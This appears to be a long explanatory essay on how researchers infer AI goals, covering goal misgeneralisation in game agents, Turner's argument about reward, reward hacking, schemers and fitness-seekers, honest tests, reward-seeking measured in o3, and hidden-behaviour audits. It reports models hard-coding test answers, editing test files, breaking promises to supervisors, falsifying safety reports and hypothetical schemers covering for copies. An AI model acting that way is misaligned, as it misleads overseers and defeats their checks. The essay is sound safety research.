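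The network also produced value estimates, which suggested a different goal. Langosco and colleagues used an *actor-critic* method, in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses the moves, and another, the critic, estimates the value of the current state. The learning algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the actor. Across 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable wall, the estimates peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stop there.

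Armstrong and colleagues trained a better agent by identifying the candidate goals and having a person choose between them. Their method compares the training levels with unrewarded images from the new levels and produces two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looks at a typical image for each and picks the intended one, which adds information about the goal that the original training levels could not provide. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and they tested it only on this game.

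### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in mazes. They trained one agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small region during training helped, but location still influenced the agent unless the region was quite large.

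Another agent was trained in mazes to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted it to seek yellow things or lines, and the training mazes gave it no way to distinguish the two. The intended goal is less obvious here than in the coin game, so the designer would have to spell it out.

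In the last variant, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one during training, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it had already collected.

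The reward was correct, but the learning algorithm had still turned collecting keys from a means into something like an end. This may be partly because the agent found keys more often than it opened chests, which made "collect keys" easier to learn.

### Inside the maze network

If an agent's behaviour is consistent with several goals, we could look for the goal inside its network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of Langosco's maze agents that had learned to find cheese anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region.

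They first studied its behaviour in over 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separated. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, and when the cheese was near the point where the routes separated, measured either in steps or in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

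A single fixed reward could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that the cheese and the corner are each worth 10, that reaching either ends the run, and that the discount factor is 0.9. If the corner is 8 steps away, the return for going there is about 4.8. The return for going to the cheese is about 6.6 if it is 5 steps away and about 3.1 if it is 12 steps away. The agent therefore goes to the cheese in the first case and the corner in the second, with the same goal in both.

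The straight-line distance to the cheese could help decide between these explanations. If the agent maximised a discounted reward, its choice would depend on how many steps away the cheese was, but not on whether the cheese was just on the other side of a wall. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance helped predict the agent's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. This suggests that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the agent. However, leaving out the straight-line distance reduced the accuracy of the predictions only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and Mini and colleagues are cautious about whether it influences the agent at all.

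They then examined the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a picture. About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved with the cheese. To check whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. When the other maze had the cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

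Changing one activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent past the real cheese to a different part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

These edits show that the channels help control where the agent goes, but it is less clear that they represent a goal. A channel that marks the position of the cheese is more like the estimated chance of winning in Alice's poker program than like the rule that turned this estimate into a decision. After an edit, the agent may still want cheese but have a false belief about where it is.

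Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded how the presence of cheese changed the agent's activations. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and it usually behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the change a second time did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, as we would expect if the change measured how much the agent wanted it. A similar edit for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but reversing that edit did not make it less likely. When the researchers applied the cheese and corner edits together, both effects appeared.

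So experimenters can partly separate the network's processing of information about the cheese from its tendency to head for the corner. A realist about goals could reasonably count these as two competing tendencies. But the experiments don't show that the network stores two goals and switches between them, and an agent that weighs the cheese against the corner by one fixed rule could have the same parts.

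### A language model and a useless key

A language model can receive its goal in writing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid of text symbols and told it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. The model named one move at a time.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves headed towards it. About 97% of all moves were optimal, so non-optimal moves towards the key made up only around 2% of the total. Some would have occurred by chance, because in an open grid two of the four directions usually lead closer to the key.

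Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed through a key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. We would expect about 50% if it had no bias towards either route.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. However, even when there was no door, the instructions included an explanation of how to pick up keys, with emphasis on needing one to open a door. The model may have taken this as a hint to collect the key, in which case it was trying to do what it was told. An experimenter could test this by leaving out the explanation, or by marking the key with a letter unrelated to keys.

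The researchers also used *probes*, small programs trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. One probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. It usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions but was much less reliable about walls. Other probes predicted the model's future moves. The best one predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 42% before it. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7% of cases, though random guessing would succeed in about 0.1%.

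The recovered maps offer a way to tell a mistaken belief from a different goal. If a wrong move would have been right on the blurry map recovered from the model, the model may still have been aiming for the goal. On average, 58% of its wrong moves were optimal on the recovered map. But overall, its moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the recovered maps, so we can't treat those maps as an accurate record of what it believed.

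A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer changed the model's move in none of 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers always changed it. The information that guides the model's moves may be spread over many layers, but the experiment doesn't show that the model used the activations from which the probes read the map.

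We couldn't infer the model's goal even from a perfect map, because a model that avoided the square marked G would still need to represent where that square was. The researchers also ran their probes only on grids without keys, so we can't tell from the results whether the model treated the useless key as a target, a tool or an instruction.

### Goals from a system's history

Perhaps we should look at how a system came to behave as it does. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping led natural selection to preserve hearts. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) extends this idea to learning and argues that whether a system has goals depends on its history.

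Many things with functions, such as hearts, have no goals. On Butlin's account, a system can have a goal only if its learning process responds to how its outputs affect what happens next, and makes greater reward over a whole run more likely. Reinforcement learning meets this condition, but training a program to label photographs does not, because it compares each label with the correct answer without taking into account the label's later effects.

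Suppose we used the second kind of training to make a network copy every move of the CoinRun agent. The copy would run past the same coins, but on Butlin's account it would have no goals, while the original would have one even after training stopped. An interpretationist would reject this, because the same goal predicts both networks' behaviour equally well. A realist who cares only about present internal states might reject it too, if the two networks worked in the same way. Butlin replies that the original's moves have a different explanation, since it learned them because of what they led to.

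On his account, the agent's training history fairly clearly favours the coin over the wall as its goal. If the designers had removed the coin from the training levels but kept the wall, running right would have earned nothing, and the algorithm would not have reinforced it. Removing only the wall would have left the reward for running right unchanged. The history doesn't show whether the goal was the coin or the reward, because the two always came together, and Butlin himself describes goals in terms of greater reward.

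But this goal is the worst predictor of the agent's behaviour. Butlin is mainly interested in standards of success, and a standard can apply to something that fails to meet it. A heart that stops beating still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, we could say that the agent has the goal of getting the coin and fails by its own standard when it runs past it. Langosco and colleagues would say that it succeeds at something else. Both descriptions can be true if the first is about what training reinforced the agent's moves for and the second about what the agent will do next.

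An agent's training history also doesn't always settle what its goal is. The agent that learned to reach yellow lines was rewarded for reaching objects that were both yellow and lines, so nothing in its training separated colour from shape. We could ask what reward the program would have given for a red line, but the agent never received that reward, so it can't have shaped the agent.

A different problem is that, by Butlin's account, the agent that saw randomly placed coins in 2% of its training levels has the same goal as the original agent, because the coin was the only source of reward for both. But this agent is much more likely to collect a coin that the original would run past.

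## The language model that games its tests

A user asks a language model for a function that gives the day of the week for any date. Three tests check the function on three dates. The model could work out the rules of the calendar, but it writes a function that returns the expected answers for those three dates and "Monday" for all others. Every test passes, and if this happens during training, the model gets the full reward.

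We could explain this in at least four ways:

- The model wants the reward and knows that passing the tests produces it.
- It wants something that a high reward would help it get, such as influence after its training ends.
- It has a habit of writing in the expected answers, because doing so has earned rewards before.
- It wants to help the user and wrongly believes that the user only cares about the tests.

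Seeing a model cheat repeatedly doesn't tell us much about why it cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment with the word-guessing game Wordle in which models could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three models each played 20 runs of ten games, with a memory of the earlier games in the run. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Nobody trained the models between games, so the repetition can't be a habit formed by new reinforcement. A model that wanted to win would repeat a trick that worked, but so might one that tends to continue whatever pattern it finds in its memory. An experimenter could separate these explanations by devaluing the outcome, for example by convincing the model halfway through a run that winning no longer counts.

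### Turner's argument about reward

In his influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues against the view, held by many people, that reinforcement learning would produce systems that pursue reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so a reward optimiser need not represent reward internally.

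His argument starts from what reward does in *policy-gradient* learning, which adjusts a policy directly. Suppose our model writes in the expected answers about 5% of the time, which corresponds to a tendency of −3 on the scale we used for the rat's lever pressing. On one attempt this earns a reward of 1, when the average is 0.5. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, then raises the tendency by

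learning rate × (reward − average reward) × (1 − probability of the action)

With a learning rate of 1, the tendency rises by about 0.48, and the probability of doing the same thing again rises to about 7%. The reward affects only the size and direction of this change. It doesn't have to be in the model's input, and the formula has no term for why the model acted as it did.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins as it works, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press buttons and less likely to tidy up, so a robot that cares about tidy rooms has a reason to leave the button alone.

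In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably converge on a policy that maximises reward. These proofs, however, assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to find every large reward. Turner argues that if they applied to people, anyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. But a sensible agent avoids some experiences because they would change what it wants.

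The robot might also press the button by accident early in training, and reinforcement would then make another press more likely. Turner accepts this and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands its effects.

His conclusion is narrower than the title suggests, because a 2023 note limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO, which developers have often used to train language models. He also expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but as a weaker, secondary value. People seem to be like this. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over a pizza that gave them no pleasure, even if the pleasure came without any pizza, unless they were very hungry.

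### Does gaming a test refute the argument?

People use "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. One is meeting the stated requirements in an unintended way, which researchers also call *specification gaming*. The other is pursuing the score for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. The three-date function is specification gaming. Passing the tests may play the same role for our model as reaching the red object did for the agent in the maze.

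The case is harder when a test is faulty, such as one that expects "Tuesday" for a date that was a Wednesday. A correct function fails this test, so the model has to choose between doing the task and earning the reward. If it always writes in the wrong answer, it seems to fit Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, but its goal might only be to make the tests pass. To find out, we could convince it that its score now depends on a reviewer who reads the code and ignores the tests. It would still write in the wrong answer if its goal were to pass the tests, but it would write whatever the reviewer liked if its goal were a high score.

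Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is another source of evidence about their goals, but this reasoning can be ambiguous. For example, a model might write "to get a high reward, I should hard-code the answers." It might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a word it picked up from texts about AI. Even if it means the training reward, it could want that reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

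Investigators can still use such records to judge why an agent acted. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. They based this on over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but the records were incomplete and they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents.

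### Systems that do optimise a score

Some systems clearly search for high scores. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess, looks ahead through possible moves and chooses those that seem most likely to lead to a win, which is what its training rewards. A simpler example is a program that generates a hundred answers and returns the one an automatic judge scores highest. The program as a whole optimises the score, even if the network that writes the answers does not.

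These systems fall outside the scope of Turner's claim. It also isn't obvious that AlphaZero targets the reward itself, because it usually can't search to the end of the game and relies on learned estimates of who will win. If an estimate wrongly favoured a losing position, AlphaZero would head for that position.

A stronger objection is that policy-gradient training can produce a system that pursues reward. Suppose we train two networks to choose between a left button and a right button. Only one button gives a reward, and we occasionally switch which one. One network has no memory, so it can learn only a fixed tendency to press left or right. The other receives its past choices and rewards as input, and learns to change buttons after a few presses without reward. We then stop training and switch the rewarded button again. The network without memory keeps pressing as before, while the other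 soon finds the rewarded button, even though its weights no longer change.

The network with memory depends on the rewards it receives as input. If we now sent it false rewards for the wrong button, it would follow them. So even here, what the system pursues can differ from the score used to train it.

The robot had to discover the button, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites before its own reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already have representations of reward that this later training can strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model.

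He also noted that varied training might favour such thoughts. If a model trains on 100 equally common kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind is reinforced on at most 1% of tasks, while asking "what will the grader check?" could help with all of them. But varied training also favours other generally useful tendencies, such as reading the instructions carefully. And if the model quickly learns a good trick for each kind of task, thinking about the grader may add too little reward to become common.

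### Why different motives earn the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model*, which predicts an AI system's motives from the way training selects them. A motive is more likely to survive if it leads to actions that make training preserve it. For our model, the main chain of causes looks like this:

hard-coded answers → passing tests → high reward → reinforcement → influence over what the released model does → long-term power

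This is one path through a *causal graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an AI safety organisation, describes three families of motive that aim at different points in the graph:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence over the released model, or at something just before it in the chain. Reward-seekers belong to this family.
- *Schemers* aim at something that influence would bring, such as long-term power. They seek high scores as a means to it.
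- *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower motives that aim at earlier points, such as hard-coding answers or flattering users.

When hard-coding the answers earns the most reward, motives from any of these families can lead a model to do it. We can't tell from the rewards which motives a model has, because each could earn the same amount. The motives a model ends up with then depend on which ones arise easily in training and which ones training tends to preserve.

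Redwood Research gives two reasons to take reward-seekers seriously. A single goal that applies to every task is simpler than a collection of separate goals, and training may reinforce it more often. The same argument applies to schemers, but a schemer also has to work out that a high reward serves its long-term goal. This extra reasoning never changes the schemer's behaviour in training, so it may fade, leaving a system that pursues reward for its own sake.

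These are reasons to expect one motive over another, but they are not evidence that any model has it. Training may also stop long before it finds the best behaviour. Developers can also make it easier for a model with better motives to earn high reward. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that gaming the tests is acceptable. A model that tries to follow instructions can then earn high reward by gaming them, without learning to act against its developers' wishes.

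"Wants the reward" is ambiguous. A model's goal might be the reward for a whole *episode* (a series of actions that are rewarded together), or only the return that follows its current action. Developers usually give language models one reward at the end of each episode, and in that case the two goals lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour would differ if different actions in the same episode earned different rewards.

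The behavioural selection model also leaves out much of what can shape goals. Natural selection shaped human motives, but so did culture and reflection. AI systems might similarly change their goals by reasoning about them or by sharing memories. Redwood Research doubts that reward-seeking would survive much reflection, because the idea of reward is hard to apply outside training. For instance, a system with complete control over its own reward would have to decide what counted as getting more of it.

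### Where the motives would lead to different behaviour

Finding out which motive a model has requires a situation in which the motives recommend different actions. The table shows what we would expect from a pure example of each:

| Situation | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the tests earns the most reward | Games them | Games them | Games them |
| It learns that the grader penalises gaming | Stops | Stops, if this helps it keep its influence | May carry on |
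| Developers sincerely offer it control of its reward | Sets the reward to the maximum | Declines, to avoid exposing itself | Probably carries on as usual |
| It has to report misbehaviour by a copy of itself | Reports it, if reporting earns reward | May cover for the copy | Depends on its narrower motives |

Redwood Research calls the offer in the third row an *honest test*. Developers would give the model control of its own training process in an isolated computer system and tell it the truth about the situation. A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode has no reason to worry that the developers will then refuse to release it.

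But the test only works if the model believes the offer. It may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. If they train models on the results of honest tests, they may produce a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers, or a model that declines them because it wants to be released. Passing the test would then be weak evidence of good motives.

Predicting what a reward-seeker would do after its release is also difficult. If nobody is scoring its work, its goal may give it no reason to choose one action over another. It might then fall back on other motives, or behave as if it were still in training. Real models are also likely to have mixed motives. Even a small interest in long-term power could affect what a model does when it can pursue that power with almost no loss of reward.

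### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that resembles devaluing a rat's food. A model that seeks a good score should behave differently once it believes its grader rewards something else.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the instructions, but models may recognise this as a test. In one case, a model followed the users' preference, as a helpful model would, but said it should do so because graders would reward it.

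They therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, set in a world where the grader prefers one style of Python code and the users prefer another. For example, the grader might prefer list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line, while the users prefer loops.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the preferences were the other way round.
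3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

If the first copy uses them 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap in the grader's favour is 70 percentage points. The documents never showed a model following anyone's preference, so the copies could not simply imitate what they had read.

The documents had to cover two conflicting preferences because a model's beliefs about what one party wanted affected its beliefs about what the others wanted. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership supported the law and started using list comprehensions. A model with the goal of helping users might similarly assume that they shared the grader's taste. If the documents say that users want the opposite, that assumption can no longer explain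 why a model follows the grader's taste.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different target: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the researchers think the training was too weak to reverse this.

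They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew as training continued. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The percentages show how often the model broke its promise:

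| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what can't explain its results. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify safety reports, showed the same pattern.

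Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research rewarded them for passing tests. On short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15.

If the models had learned only to edit test files, their beliefs about whether a grader favours lists should not have affected their behaviour more after training than before. So the training seems to have given at least gpt-oss-120b a broader tendency to do what the grader favours. The evidence for Kimi K2.5 is weaker, but the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to another company's model.

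These results count against the expectation that reward will remain a weak, secondary motive in language models, but they don't show that the models want reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include satisfying a grader in order to protect some other goal, so a schemer could produce the same gap. Their definition also includes seeking the approval of a grader outside training. A model could seek that approval without caring about the number its learning algorithm uses.

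The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear in two of the four sets of tasks that the researchers examined most closely, and mixed in the other two. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret, because a model sometimes fails to use what it has learned from the documents.

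### Looking for a goal that researchers have planted

A method for finding motives is easier to judge when the motives are already known. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues used fictional documents to give models beliefs about what earns high scores from reward models, the programs that score their answers. According to Højmark and colleagues, the models then acted on those beliefs. Because the researchers had planted the beliefs, they could check whether the behaviour matched them.

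*AuditBench* (2026) does this on a larger scale, with 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours. The models learned these behaviours from either conversations that demonstrated them or documents that described them. An AI investigator then questioned each model, using various tools, and tried to name the hidden behaviour. It did best with tools for testing a model without examining the model's internal workings.

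That is encouraging for anyone who can only talk to a model, but a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Some models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which a model with a reason to hide its goal would not do. Højmark and colleagues worry similarly about their own check, because a small amount of training may have given their three models only a superficial wish to please.

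Evidence from inside a model can help when the model doesn't mention its grader. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. Højmark and colleagues report that in about 5% of the sampled episodes, this activity showed signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. A realist about goals should take this causal role seriously. But a model needs to represent its grader whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or only needs it for something else, so the representation doesn't show which is true, just as the maze agent's map of the cheese didn't show how much the agent wanted the cheese.

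## Language models that choose their tasks

One way to find out a language model's preferences is to let it choose what to do. Suppose we show a model two questions from a public forum, one about what makes fungi so interesting and one about which washing machine to buy, and tell it to choose one and answer it. It picks the fungi question, and does so again when we swap the order.

If a language model chooses to write about fungi rather than washing machines, an economist could call this a revealed preference. The model may want to write about fungi, or its policy may just produce text about fungi more readily. The difference matters for more than prediction, because some theories of welfare hold that things go badly for anyone who doesn't get what they want.

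### Choices that models have to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most earlier studies had asked models what they would prefer, and nothing followed from the answer. Here the model named its choice on the first line and then had to do what it had chosen. There were three experiments:

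- **Length.** The model chose between two versions of a task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues.
- **Questions.** The model chose between questions from different categories. The researchers took 180 from the website Quora and added 20 artificial "leisure" questions. Each model faced 900 pairs.
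- **Work.** The model chose between realistic tasks from different sectors of the economy, taken from OpenAI's GDPval collection. The researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models didn't know this would happen.

To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate players. If options A and B have scores a and b, and A comes first, the model picks A with probability

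1/(1 + 10^(−(a − b + α)/400))

where α is the model's *position bias*, a bonus for whichever option comes first. Apart from the bonus, this is the Boltzmann-rational model from the corridor with two options and a different unit.

Making the model do the task it chooses follows a practice in experimental economics, where people are given what they choose so that they have a reason to choose honestly. This works because people care which prize they get. The only stake for a model is which task it does, and we are trying to find out whether it cares about that. The design does at least base the preference on what the model does, and not only on what it says it would do.

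### Tedious work and unwelcome truths

Models chose the shorter version more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the two kinds of task had outputs of the same length. This gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and a standard index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

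Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, also have right answers. A model that gets each temperature right 99% of the time has a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 and a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160, so it might choose the shorter list to avoid mistakes. The capability trend counts against this explanation, since better models should make fewer mistakes. A tedious task that nobody can get wrong, such as listing any 160 words, would be a better test of tedium aversion.

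The researchers also had the models label 514 questions for 15 features, then estimated how much each feature mattered with the others held constant. The last column converts the scores into the chance of choosing a question with the feature over an otherwise similar one without it:

| Feature of the question | Score | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer could help a lot | +204 | 76% |
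| The answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

The third row held for all 20 models. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "covert sycophancy", because they read it as models avoiding questions where honesty would disappoint users, rather than flattering them as older models did. That reading is plausible, but in the experiment the model always had another question to answer, and nobody was waiting for an answer to the one it didn't choose. We would need a different test to learn whether models also become evasive when an unwelcome question is the only one they are given. The scores also depend on each model's own labels, and their labels agreed only moderately on which questions had this feature.

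In the work experiment, the models tended to favour professional, scientific and technical tasks and to avoid real estate. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found *emergent*, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to dislike real estate, and good reason to want one that will sort long lists. But models first learn from human writing, in which people complain about tedious work and rank each other's jobs. The researchers acknowledge that they could not compare their models with versions that had only this first stage of training.

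Models can pick up preferences from very weak evidence of what people like. In an experiment in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models read that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another, as anyone who wanted more money would do even if they didn't care about the currency. The models still favoured options in the currency people had chosen, almost as strongly as when people actually preferred it (effect sizes of 0.72 and 0.82). In its written answers, GPT-4o always attributed the choice to a human preference for that currency.

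### Fewer cycles in more capable models

If a model's choices reflect a ranking, they should contain few cycles, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) had already looked for such a ranking in models' *stated* preferences. The researchers gave models pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and asked which they preferred. A utility function fitted the answers, and the fit was better for more capable models. The researchers concluded that models develop value systems of their own and don't just repeat opinions from their training data.

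Wang and colleagues found the same trend when models had to carry out their choices. Among their 20 models, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles on the Quora questions was −0.67.

Part of this comes from position bias. Suppose a model always picks the first question it sees, and the order is random. Each of the three comparisons between A, B and C is then a coin toss. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so a quarter of triplets will contain one. Some of the weaker models came close to always picking the first option. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between work tasks, being listed first multiplied a task's odds of being chosen by 257.

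Without the six most position-biased models, the correlation for the Quora questions weakens to −0.60. A second measure, which uses only the models' rank order, weakens from −0.65 to −0.43, which could easily be chance with 14 models (p = 0.13). In the work experiment, the same correction leaves almost no trend (−0.25, p = 0.42). Wang and colleagues prefer the uncorrected figures because they consider preferences with cycles incoherent whatever the cause. But a model that always picks the first option is consistent if we describe its options as "first" and "second", just as the dinner guest was consistent once we mentioned the last apple. Such a model follows a rule about positions, so we learn almost nothing from the experiment about how it ranks questions.

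More capable models also had stronger preferences, meaning their choices were further from 50–50. As with the noisy agent in the corridor, we can't tell from this whether they care more about the difference between two questions or more reliably choose the one they prefer. Either would reduce the number of cycles, because a model that chooses almost at random produces cycles even if it has a consistent underlying ranking.

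### A want or a ready output

The leisure questions scored highest with nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. The researchers created them by first telling each model 20 times to write about a topic of its choice. Of the 400 essays, 336 were contemplative in tone, and the most common themes were memory and attention. Another language model then read essays and wrote a casual forum question that might have prompted each one. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special.

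The models therefore preferred questions whose answers they already tended to write. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for leisure over work. But a policy that makes an essay about memory likely when the prompt leaves the topic open may also make one likely when the prompt offers memory as one of two topics, so choosing memory doesn't necessarily show that the model likes the topic.

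The free sessions don't settle whether the models want anything. When the same models had free time with a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards drawing fractals and simulating simple artificial life, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. This is consistent with a policy whose most likely output depends on the setting. But people also spend a free afternoon differently in a library than in a workshop, and we don't conclude from this that they want nothing.

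An experiment could separate the two explanations by making the model earn its favourite question with a different kind of output:

1. **Match the questions for readiness.** The experimenter measures how often the model writes about each topic unprompted, and how probable its own answers are under its policy. She then looks for pairs that match on both measures but between which the model still has a consistent favourite. If there are none, readiness may be all there is to the preference.
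2. **Make the model work for the favourite.** The model sorts 80 words, and an accurate list earns it the question it favours. The correct list is the same whichever question is the prize, so a tendency to write readily about fungi does nothing to improve the sorting.
3. **Reverse the rule.** Now a list with mistakes earns the favourite. A model that wants the question has a reason to sort badly.

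The third step is the most informative, because a model may sort as well as it can regardless of the prize. If it sorted well under one rule and badly under the other, and did the opposite when we swapped the prizes, it would be hard to deny that the question was its goal. If its sorting didn't change, that would be weaker evidence that the question wasn't its goal, since a trained tendency to do every task properly could outweigh a modest want.

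A more obvious test would be to train the model to write spontaneously about a dull subject, such as drainage regulations, and see whether it then chose tasks on that subject. But the training might also make the model prefer the subject, rather than only making it write about it more often.

### Whether the preferences do any other work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a test close to the second step. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains, such as animals and countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers in each domain. On average, these functions predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. Developers presumably did not intend some of the preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a LessWrong forum post about the study, mentions that models valued atheists and Muslims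 much more highly than Christians.

The researchers then put such outcomes at stake in a competition to test whether models would perform better for the ones they ranked higher. Wang and colleagues report no reliable effect. A ranking that predicts 94% of a model's answers about outcomes may therefore not make the model work harder for the outcomes it ranks higher.

The models may not have believed that anything depended on their performance. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, a reader suggested raising the stakes to human lives but noted that it would then be hard to keep an essay-writing task realistic. The reply was that making the stakes more obvious creates a different problem, because models also pick up on cues about what the experimenter wants.

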